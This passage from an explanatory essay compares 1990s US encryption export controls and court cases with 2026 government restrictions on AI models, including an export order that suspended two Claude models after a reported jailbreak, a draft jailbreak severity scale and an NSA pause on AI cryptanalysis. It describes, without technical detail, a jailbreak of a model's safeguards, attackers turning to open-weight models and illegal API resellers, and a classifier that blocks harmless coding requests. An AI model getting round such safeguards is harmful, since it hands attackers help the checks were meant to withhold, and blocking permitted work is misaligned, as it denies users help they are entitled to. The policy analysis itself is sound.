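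Fletcher emphasized that her ruling was narrow and did not treat all software as speech. According to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, the court withdrew the opinion later in 1999 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government changed the regulations before they could decide it.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. Officials told him that four of his five programs came under the controls. He could export a printed textbook chapter containing code, but might need a licence to export it in electronic form. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. The judges added that national security can outweigh that protection, but that the government must show the harms are "real, not merely conjectural". This test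 is much more demanding than Richey's. Because new regulations had come out that January, the judges sent the case back to the trial judge without applying the test to the controls.

Karn's case had also returned to a lower court, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. The three lawsuits established that source code is protected speech, at least in the Sixth Circuit, but never settled whether the export controls were constitutional.

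The First Amendment restricts the government, so it would not stop an AI company from refusing to write an encryption program. It could matter if the government required a licence to publish an open-weight model. But the publisher would probably have a harder case than Bernstein, because Fletcher's reasoning relied on people reading source code, and the billions of numbers in a model's files mean very little to a human reader.

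### The government's case

William Crowell, the NSA's deputy director, said in Karn's case that intercepting foreign communications was essential to national defence. The State Department warned that terrorists and drug smugglers, as well as foreign armies, could use encryption. Critics replied that surveys had found hundreds of encryption products abroad, so anyone who wanted one could get it.

The National Research Council committee sided with the government on one point, concluding that the controls had significantly slowed the use of encryption. More than half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States, and very few foreign companies built encryption into general-purpose software. People could download a separate encryption program, but this was less convenient, and companies were reluctant to rely on software without an established vendor. The controls therefore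 affected what most people got by default. Much of the traffic that intelligence agencies intercepted around the world was still unencrypted.

It also pointed out two weaknesses in the government's case. Major powers developed their own encryption, so restricting American products did not affect them. Few people used encryption even in the United States, where it was legal, which suggests low use abroad was partly due to lack of interest. Outsiders cannot measure how much intelligence the controls preserved, because the relevant records are secret. The delay was probably real, but it must have mostly affected ordinary users and targets without the skill or motivation to look for something better.

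An AI safeguard may similarly stop people who accept whatever a popular product gives them, even if experts have other options. This helps substantially when many likely wrongdoers are unskilled, but much less when the main threat is a foreign intelligence service.

### The reforms of 1996 and 2000

The National Research Council committee recommended in 1996 that the government relax the controls step by step but not abolish them. It wanted products with 56-bit DES to be easy to export, as long as vendors gave the government full technical specifications. The controls exposed American companies to spying when they communicated with partners abroad, reduced the choice of strong products at home, and helped foreign companies compete. If customers abroad switched to foreign products with even stronger encryption, the United States would lose both the sales and its influence over which products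 the world used. The committee accepted that its proposal might mean losing some intelligence in the short term, but it thought the remaining controls would "buy time" for the agencies to adapt.

President Clinton made a more cautious change that November with *Executive Order 13026* (1996), which concerned encryption products that his administration was moving from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. In a memorandum of the same day (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1996), Clinton cited the growing use of encryption to protect privacy and the importance of the market to the economy. He also said the Commerce Department could control exports without compromising foreign policy. If a future law prevented adequate controls, encryption would go back on the munitions list.

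Exporters of dual-use goods usually face lighter rules, but the Commerce Department treated encryption more strictly. It exempted most other software that was publicly available or that foreigners could already get elsewhere. The new regulations, published in the Federal Register (1996), were also part of a plan for worldwide key management. A company could export 56-bit products for two years if it promised to develop key recovery, in which someone keeps a spare key that the authorities can obtain. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, called key recovery "dangerous" in *President Takes First Steps Towards Clipper 3.1.1* (1996) and said it would create a global system of government surveillance without privacy safeguards.

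Key recovery never became popular. At the end of 1998, a few months after the Electronic Frontier Foundation had broken DES, the government dropped it as a condition for exporting 56-bit products. The largest change took effect in January 2000, when the government let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most of the world after one technical review. Programmers could also publish source code online if they notified the government. The basic licence requirement and embargoes on a few countries remained, but the new exceptions covered most ordinary sales.

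Officials presented the change as a balance between national security, public safety, privacy and commerce. Vermeer attributes the end of the controls to legislation and the First Amendment cases. Both put pressure on the government, but Congress never passed the main bills to free encryption exports, and no court had struck down the rules in a final decision. The growth of online commerce probably mattered at least as much, since shops and banks needed encryption that customers in every country could use.

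### How far the comparison with AI goes

Export controls restricted who could receive a product and how strong its encryption could be, but vendors did not have to judge each use. A Netscape browser with 40-bit encryption gave the same weak protection to a shopping order and a drug smuggler's message, and Netscape did not have to read either. An AI refusal can be much more precise than an export limit, but the provider has to inspect what its customers are doing.

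Vendors had some responsibility for how customers used their products. A licence for a product on the munitions list named a recipient and the permitted uses. The exporter had to write those limits into the sales contract and take reasonable steps to enforce them, or face penalties. According to the National Research Council, government enforcement was slow and uncertain, but it did happen. Trusted access programmes are the closest equivalent in AI. Allowing banks stronger encryption was a similar arrangement, although banks qualified because of the type of institution they were.

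Vermeer finds that encryption and AI are both dual use and raise legitimate security concerns. In both cases the finished product is not a physical object, though it needs hardware to run. But encryption began as a government technology and found commercial uses later, whereas businesses have led AI development. He also thinks the spread of encryption probably posed smaller risks than those people now discuss for AI.

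His two main lessons are that the controls worked better while officials, academics and companies agreed on their purpose, and that the later conflict left lasting distrust of the NSA. He also warns against policies that set national security against economic strength, because the encryption controls damaged both American business and computer security. The larger risks of AI could justify accepting more of that damage, but software would be no easier to contain once people had copies of it.

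That problem applies mainly to open-weight models, which spread the way PGP did. A government can restrict a hosted model by giving orders to the company that runs it, as the United States did with Anthropic's Claude models in 2026.

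## Government limits on AI access in 2026

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to two of Anthropic's AI models. Later that year, the NSA reportedly asked American AI companies to pause their research into breaking encryption. Both cases resemble the encryption controls of the 1990s more than an ordinary AI refusal does, because the government was trying to decide who could use a technology.

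### The export order

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 has strong safeguards because it is for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic offered it only to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. Before the release, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private groups and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

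At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a government order to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. The order did not require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone and kept its other models available. Netscape had faced a similar problem with its browser downloads in the 1990s.

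The order's legal basis is unclear. Anthropic says the letter cited national security authorities without detailing the concern, and the company's statements of June 12 and June 30 do not name a statute or regulation. *Fable's Return and Fallout* attributes the order to the Department of Commerce, which has handled most encryption exports since 1996. Commerce's involvement would fit the order's wording, since American export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The NSA employee's warning to Hellman's group in 1977 relied on the same idea.

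The order followed a report in which Amazon researchers described a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding. It argued that no provider can currently prevent every jailbreak, and that finding a narrow one should not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. If the government applied the same standard to every company, Anthropic wrote, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair process that is set out in law and based on technical facts.

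Anthropic's best evidence came from testing other models. Less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that Anthropic tried, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7 and its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, also produced the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. This is fairly strong evidence that the reported results did not depend on anything special about Fable 5. It is weaker evidence about what else the same method might have produced, although Anthropic says the method did not expose any capability unique to Mythos 5.

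Anthropic described the results as routine defensive work that Fable 5 blocks only out of caution. That description seems fair for the vulnerabilities, which Anthropic had called minor and previously known. It is harder to apply to the demonstration, because Anthropic also says that it automatically blocks Fable 5 from generating exploits, and a demonstration can be hard to distinguish from an exploit.

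On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organizations. It lifted the export controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day.

### What Anthropic changed and promised

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The model may still give some information in a very small fraction of cases, but Anthropic says it is not detailed enough to help an attacker. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

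The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more, so outsiders cannot work out how many mistaken blocks the company accepted for each risky answer it prevented.

The security benefit may have been small, because blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that had reproduced the report's results in Anthropic's tests. Opus 4.8 may refuse some of these requests under its own safeguards. Even so, the new classifier probably did more to address the government's concern about Fable 5 than to keep this information from attackers.

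When the controls ended, Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- It will give designated government partners early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and their safeguards before a broad release.
- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the government and share the new safeguards for independent testing. It will also provide its reports on threats before publishing them, and take part in a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.
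- It will set up teams and provide computing power for joint research on AI security.
- It will work with the government and other companies toward a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Anthropic says the commitments combine work it was already doing with new proposals. It did not say that the government had demanded them in return for lifting the controls. But after losing its two newest models for more than two weeks, Anthropic has an obvious reason to keep officials informed, even if the standard is voluntary. It also asked for regulation that applies equally to all developers of frontier models, which would prevent rivals from gaining customers through restrictions on Anthropic alone.

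### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The June dispute was partly about how serious a jailbreak has to be before a government should act. Companies and officials had no agreed way to measure severity, so Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic published an early version, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), with four criteria.

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
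|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools or weaker models can do the same | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many different targets and tasks the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
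| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted researcher keeps it secret | It is already public |

The total score sets a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If a jailbreak provides no capability gain, scoring stops and it is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to find or use.

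Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month would get a higher rating, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today because every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same answer from the model no longer has value to an attacker.

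By that reasoning, the technique in the Amazon report would probably have been rated CJS-0 or close to it, since every other model Anthropic tested could produce the demonstration. Anthropic drafted the scale just after arguing that the government had overreacted. But comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is sensible whoever proposes it, because blocking an answer does little good if an attacker can easily get it elsewhere.

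Adding the scores can understate the danger of a jailbreak. One that could cause enormous damage loses points if only one trusted researcher knows about it, although that could change overnight. Assessors can therefore raise the final level above the calculated one, but they cannot lower it. They might raise it if a single answer reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the company has no quick way to fix the jailbreak. The rule is cautious, but it means that two assessors who agree on all four scores may still disagree on the final level.

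The draft also does not specify the severity level at which a government should restrict a model. Anthropic promises to start work immediately on a fix for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. A shared rating might have helped the two sides discuss the Amazon report in June, but it would not have settled whether an export order was justified.

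### Whether a hosted model is easier to control

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI. It advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. Such checks could have kept Fable 5 available to Americans in June, but they would require people to prove who they are before using a general-purpose product. They would not have helped the foreign employees whom the order barred from using their own company's models.

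Critics often object that export controls bind companies that obey the law while the capability spreads elsewhere. Anthropic's tests support this objection in the Fable case. The order made Fable 5 unavailable, but anyone who had downloaded Kimi K2.7 could still use it to find the flaws described in the Amazon report. Defenders lost a tool for finding and fixing vulnerabilities.

The usual reply is that a company can cut off access to a model it hosts, whereas nobody had that control over published mathematics. Prosecutors could do little to contain PGP, but the government needed only one letter to Anthropic to stop everyone from using Fable 5. It could also restore access in stages, starting with selected American organizations.

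This reply is right about access to a particular model, but how much that access matters depends on how far the model is ahead of others that people can use. Fable 5 had no apparent lead over other models for the flaws in the Amazon report. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model, so restricting it could deny attackers capabilities they can't get elsewhere. But this would work only until another developer catches up, and export controls on an American company give foreign developers no reason to slow down.

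VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down. He writes that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and he compares the reviews to "a secret regulatory regime", though he generally approves of the government's approach. Reviewing a model before release at least avoids cutting off people who already depend on it. But if the reviews are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the government treats companies equally or has good technical reasons for its decisions. Anthropic's main complaints about the June order concerned these same two issues.

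### The NSA and AI research on encryption

By the summer of 2026, AI models were producing new results in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break encryption. In July, Anthropic announced that researchers using an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found improved attacks on two cryptographic methods. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use.

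HAWK was a candidate for post-quantum cryptography, methods meant to resist future quantum computers. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought AI had become good at attacking cryptography at an ideal time, because the world was still choosing and adopting the new methods. If AI failed to break them, people would have more reason to trust them.

The companies then found weaknesses in older encryption that people already rely on. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making much faster progress than expected. The companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials worried that China might steal the work.

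On December 3, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted them to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Three days later, two unnamed people told Reuters that Google had also paused, and one of them said Anthropic had held off since October. VandeHei was less certain that all the companies had complied.

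Under an earlier arrangement, academics voluntarily sent the NSA their papers before publication and research continued, whereas the agency's request to the AI companies reportedly stopped research. According to the Reuters story in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), the agency was considering further measures. These included security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work, a first look at significant code-breaking results, and limits on how commercial AI users could search for weaknesses in encryption. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

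OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide how such research proceeds and who sees the results. He called encryption a special case because the government has a strong interest in it, so he was not necessarily endorsing similar control over other AI research. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that the plan would fail because foreign companies would do the work Americans could not.

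Soghoian's objection is stronger here than it would have been for Fable 5. A government can withhold a hosted model, but it cannot stop a mathematician or a foreign model from finding the same weakness independently. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had made such discoveries separately. A Reuters source said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, a long pause could use up most of the American lead.

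Security clearances would also cause a problem because AI companies employ researchers from many countries. One source said that some non-American cryptographers might be forbidden to see their own work if the government classified it. The proposal could revive the free-speech arguments from the 1990s encryption cases, but those cases concerned people who wanted to publish source code. A judge might decide that running a model to look for weaknesses is conduct, not speech.

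### Refusals that protect encryption

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said the weaknesses they had discovered were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and posed no immediate threat to the public. The findings did not affect the federal government's post-quantum standards. The statement did not mention a pause, but the companies had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to keep their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

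In the 1990s, the government used export controls to weaken ordinary people's encryption so that it could read messages abroad. The new safeguards are supposed to keep people's encryption from being broken. So someone who supported the cryptographers then could reasonably support these refusals today.

But blocking such requests also hinders researchers who want to make encryption safer. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged that people come to trust encryption after it survives repeated attempts to break it. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

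Deciding who should be exempt is also difficult. A company can authorize a tester to attack its own servers, but nobody can give that permission for a widely used encryption method, because nobody owns the mathematics behind it. A provider would have to judge the researcher or the likely use of the result. In July, Anthropic had put testing cryptographic protocols for research in its low-risk class, where it expected to allow many requests. The companies have not said how the new safeguards distinguish such tests from developing an attack.

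The case for delay is stronger here than for an ordinary software flaw. A software company can often fix a flaw with an update, while replacing an encryption method may take years because so many systems depend on it. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems to post-quantum methods over several years, and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. If refusals delay attackers from finding a weakness by even a few months, more systems will have switched methods by then.

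Secrecy makes it harder for others to prepare. On December 2, the NSA and two other federal offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use. They said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" but did not name the affected methods. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes experts trying to work out the details from hints. The head of Cloudflare, an internet company that had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem affected both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the main methods behind encrypted web traffic. Soghoian worries that organizations will break important systems by rushing to replace their encryption. Naming the methods would help them decide what to replace first, but it would also show attackers where to look.

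The NSA both protects American systems and breaks other people's encryption, and learning of new weaknesses first would help it do both. In *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, Wheatley (2026) reports Soghoian's complaint that outsiders can never tell whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge at the agency. The government has a process for deciding whether to disclose security flaws it discovers, but Soghoian considers it biased toward secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics of encryption. He would like people outside the intelligence agencies to take part in such decisions. Without an outside check, the public would have to trust the NSA to get a weakness fixed even when the agency would rather use it.

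## What restrictions did to sales, misuse and security

How much misuse a restriction prevents depends largely on what share of determined misusers can find an equivalent elsewhere and how long it takes them. Researchers have measured parts of this for music, computer games and encryption, and more recently for AI models.

### What copy protection did to sales

The Betamax case has the best-known outcome but provides the weakest evidence. Within a few years of the ruling, Americans were spending more on renting and buying prerecorded tapes than on cinema tickets, so Jack Valenti's warnings to Congress were badly wrong. But this doesn't show how the ruling affected the studios. It applied to the whole country at once, so there is no unaffected group to compare with, and the studios might have earned even more if Sony had also paid them a royalty. Their tape income also came from films they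 had chosen to release, not from the home taping that the Supreme Court allowed.

Music is a better test because the record companies dropped their copy protection at different times. Online shops used to sell songs with digital rights management (DRM), software that limits how buyers can copy and play a file. EMI, one of the four major record companies, removed DRM from its whole catalogue in April 2007. The other three, Sony, Universal and Warner, finished doing so in April 2009. For those two years, shops sold similar albums with and without DRM.

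Zhang (2014), in *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, used this gap to study the American sales of 5,864 albums by 634 artists. She compared the change in EMI's digital sales with the change in the other companies' over the same months, a method called difference-in-differences. This cancels out anything that raised everyone's sales equally, such as the growth of Apple's iTunes shop. She estimated that EMI's digital sales were about 10% higher than they otherwise would have been, with a range of 8% to 13% depending on which albums she included and what else she controlled for.

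Most of the benefit went to obscure music. Sales rose by 30% for albums that had sold fewer than 25,000 copies in their first three years. For albums that had sold more than a million, Zhang found no clear effect. The true effect could be anything from a fall of about 32% to a rise of about 23%, so removing the locks may have hurt sales of the biggest hits.

DRM had apparently reduced record companies' sales by preventing some people from sharing music with friends. Zhang concludes that people discovered artists through this sharing. The evidence comes from artists such as Al Green, who had released albums through both EMI and another major company. After EMI unlocked its albums, these artists' less popular albums at other companies also sold better. EMI's head of digital operations, Barney Wragg, had thought that DRM made music cumbersome to use, but convenience would not explain this increase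 because EMI's decision had not made the other companies' albums any easier to use.

Zhang did not measure piracy, which may have increased along with sales. EMI also chose when to remove its copy protection, so the test was not a true experiment, though she found no sign that its sales had already been growing faster than other labels'.

Games seem to show the opposite. Denuvo is a form of DRM that many publishers add to PC games. William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, studied 86 Denuvo games released on the online shop Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Sales figures for most games are not public, so he estimated revenue from new user reviews and active player counts, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*. He found that once a game's protection was cracked, its weekly revenue was about 19%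 lower on average.

The total loss depended on when a game was cracked. WN Hub reports that a game cracked in its release week lost about 20% of its revenue, compared with 5% for a game cracked after six weeks and almost nothing after twelve. By then most people who were going to buy the game had done so. According to TechSpot, Volckmann found no feature, such as price, popularity or genre, that predicted an early crack. He therefore treated the timing as random, which makes the comparison fairer than if pirates had always cracked the most popular games first.

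According to heise online's *Games*, he also concluded that publishers have little reason to keep Denuvo for more than three months, because players generally dislike it and it can cause technical problems. TechSpot reports that several large publishers already remove it some months after release.

Zhang's and Volckmann's results differ because they compared different things. Zhang compared locked albums with unlocked ones. People could already copy songs from CDs and share them online, so the locks on downloads can hardly have delayed anyone who wanted a pirated copy. She was mainly measuring the sharing and sales that the locks prevented. Volckmann compared games that all had Denuvo but lost its protection at different times. A buyer who avoids Denuvo would avoid all of them, so his estimate leaves out those lost sales. It measures the value of a delay during which pirates had no other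 copy to use.

A refusal is more like the music locks if another AI model will give the same answer, and more like Denuvo if none will. But both studies measured a seller's revenue, whereas most refusals are meant to protect other people from harm. A game earns most of its money in the first few weeks, and there is no reason to expect harm from a cyberattack or a weapon to follow that schedule.

### How much encryption people could get elsewhere

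Critics of the US export controls on encryption argued that foreigners could buy it elsewhere. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted encryption products from outside the United States. They searched the web, read trade magazines and asked for information on mailing lists, and found 805 products from 35 countries, compared with 656 from 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 used ciphers with longer keys than the 56-bit DES standard.

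Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work. That calls for some caution, though a list of named products is easy to check. More seriously, a count of products doesn't show how many people used them. Hoffman and colleagues cite a 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, which found that American software still dominated the world market. It also found that customers could not tell how strong a product's encryption was. Some chose foreign products because American ones looked weaker, even though a foreign product might be less secure than advertised.

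The export controls helped at least one foreign competitor. Hoffman and colleagues quote a government advisory committee's account of Brokat, a German company that offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. In about four years, Brokat grew from almost nothing to hold half of the European internet banking market. Encryption accounted for 10% or less of its revenue, so American companies were losing sales of other software too. Because banks are lawful customers, their switching shows that the controls lost American companies business, but it is much weaker evidence about whether criminals and foreign armies switched.

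In 2016, governments were debating whether to require backdoors, which would let investigators read encrypted data. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated an earlier count and found 865 products from 55 countries. Of these, 546 came from outside the United States, and 44% of those foreign products were free. The researchers collected many of the entries from readers of Schneier's blog and newsletter, and they call the total a lower bound. They saw no difference in quality between American and foreign products, but they relied heavily on marketing material, which is a poor guide to whether encryption is secure.

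Other people can also continue a program after its developers abandon it. The anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a free encryption program, abandoned it in 2014, but Schneier and colleagues found at least three successors based on its code, in France, Germany and Tanzania. A government that forced one company to weaken or withdraw such a program would have little effect on the other versions.

Schneier and colleagues conclude that terrorists and organized criminals could easily avoid a backdoor, so it would catch only careless or lazy criminals and would mostly affect innocent people. They show convincingly that alternatives exist, but they did not observe anyone switching to them, and the National Research Council had found that few people bothered to. Careless criminals can also do a lot of damage, and neither survey estimates how many there are.

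Schneier and colleagues also wrote that the 1999 survey had shown the export controls did nothing to reduce the availability of encryption. The survey could not show that, because it counted products while the controls were in force, and nobody knows how many there would have been without them. There might even have been fewer, since companies like Brokat would have faced more American competition.

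### A weakness that outlasted the export rules

The export rules were still harming internet security in 2015, fifteen years after the government had relaxed them. When a browser connects to a secure website, it sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, and the website's server chooses one. In the 1990s the list included "export-grade" methods so that the weaker browsers that Americans were allowed to sell abroad would still work. Some of these methods relied on 512-bit public keys, which are weak despite their length because an attacker can use mathematical shortcuts instead of trying every possible key. After the rules changed, many servers still accepted the old methods to stay compatible with old software.

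On March 3, 2015, researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker who intercepted a connection could alter the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption from the server. The server then sent a weak key, which several popular browsers accepted because of bugs. The attacker could break the key in a few hours and use it until the server replaced it, which often did not happen until the server restarted.

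Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet every day to count the servers at risk. On the day of the announcement, 36.7% of the servers with certificates that browsers trust accepted the weak keys, and in a later scan the figure was 6.5%. On March 10, the websites of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission were still listed as vulnerable.

A second attack, Logjam, exploited a flaw in the protocol, so it did not depend on a faulty browser. It targeted Diffie-Hellman, a method that lets two computers agree on a secret key over a public connection. The server signed its reply, but the signature did not cover whether it had chosen normal or export-grade encryption. An attacker could therefore request the weaker export-grade version and pass the reply to the browser as a normal one. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues found in March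 2015 that 8.4% of the secure sites among the million most popular domains were vulnerable.

Most of the computation needed to break Diffie-Hellman depends only on a large prime number that the server uses, and 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same one. After a week of preliminary computing for that prime, researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. Programmers had added the prime to Apache, a widely used web server program, in 2005 to support export-grade encryption, which most exporters had stopped needing five years earlier.

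Adrian and colleagues note that the original key sizes were supposed to be weak enough for the NSA to break but too strong for anyone else. By 2015 a university team could break them. These scans counted vulnerable servers, not attacks, so they do not show how many people the weakness harmed. An attacker also had to be able to intercept the connection. Most of the problem was fairly easy to fix once it was public, and Threatpost later reported Adrian's estimate that about 1% of servers still supported export-grade Diffie-Hellman.

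AI refusals are unlikely to leave behind the kind of weakness that export-grade encryption did. That encryption reduced security for everyone who used it, and thousands of server operators each had to remove it. A refusal withholds help from a user, and the provider of a hosted model can change its classifiers for everyone at once. Requiring providers to build in access for investigators would be a closer parallel, because attackers might eventually learn to use that access too.

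### How far open-weight models trail

An attacker who cannot get help from the best hosted model can wait until an open-weight model is equally good. Several groups have estimated how long that takes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (October 2026) estimates the delay for cybersecurity skills by finding when hosted models first reached the score of the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute also studied these skills. *How far behind are open models?* combines results from 17 benchmarks, or standard tests, of various abilities.

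| Estimate | What it covers | Lag behind the best hosted models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | General capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, August 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
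| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The lag is longer on private benchmarks, perhaps because developers cannot train their models on questions they have never seen. If so, public benchmarks somewhat overstate how well open-weight models would do on unfamiliar tasks, which include most real attacks. A single figure for the lag also leaves out differences between tasks. The lag was zero for the flaws in Amazon's report on Fable 5, which Kimi K2.7 also found.

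Going by these figures, refusals by the best hosted models can delay a determined attacker in cybersecurity by roughly half a year. The delay will be shorter if the attacker finds a jailbreak or another hosted model that doesn't refuse, and may be longer if the attacker lacks the skill or computing power to run a large open-weight model. The wait starts again with the new capabilities of each better hosted model, so refusals could keep such an attacker about half a year behind the best tools for as long as the lag lasts. This is most useful if defenders use the better model to fix flaws in the meantime.

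*Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, an opinion article in Just Security, similarly argues that export controls may gain time but can no longer determine which country leads in AI. It reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the past year on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. This shows how easily people everywhere can get such models, though downloads are a poor measure of use and a worse one of misuse.

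### Which models attackers use

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks and gave one of the few official descriptions of what attackers use. It attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to hacking frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The frameworks let AI agents carry out attacks, though their developers originally intended them for authorized security tests. The resellers sell illegal access to models.

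This supports the critics' claim that attackers have alternatives, but the NCSC did not say how many attackers used each kind of model or why they chose open-weight ones. Refusals may have had an effect, possibly a small one, by driving some attackers away from hosted models. Others may just have wanted something cheap. The trade in illegal access suggests that some still find hosted models worth paying for, despite the refusals and the risk of losing the account.

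The NCSC also said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave them no capability a typical attacker lacked. AI was making the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Blocking only the most advanced requests would probably not have prevented many of these attacks, because they did not depend on advanced capabilities. A provider could still slow the attacks or make them more expensive by closing the accounts of attackers who relied on its models.

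Three weeks earlier, the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. AI was helping software companies find and fix far more flaws than before, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. But *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. The later report doesn't contradict this, because attackers can use AI more often without exploiting flaws as quickly as companies find them. Refusals might have been holding attackers back, but attackers might also have had enough old flaws to exploit, or needed more time.

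### The missing measurement

No published study appears to measure how much harm AI refusals prevent. Providers can count the requests they block, but some of those come from lawful users, and a blocked attacker may get help elsewhere. Victims usually can't tell which model an attacker used, or whether another model refused first.

Suppose 100 people ask a hosted model to help them break into company networks, and it refuses them all. That afternoon, 70 of them get equivalent help from an open-weight model, while 20 wait six months for it and 10 give up. The refusals have then stopped 10 people and delayed 20. If no other model could help for six months, the same refusals would stop 10 people and delay 90. The provider's records would show 100 refusals in both cases. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks takes into account what an attacker gains over existing tools, but it doesn't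 estimate how many attackers would go and find those tools.

Researchers could borrow the methods of the music and game studies. Providers change their safeguards at different times, as record companies did when they dropped DRM, so researchers could check whether particular kinds of attack become more or less common after each change. The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 was one abrupt change, but it was brief and affected defenders as well as attackers. A better study would need providers to share records of blocked requests and closed accounts, and investigators to record which models attackers had used. Even then, it would be hard to track someone who was refused by one company and then downloaded a model to use in private.

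## How often automated rules block lawful use

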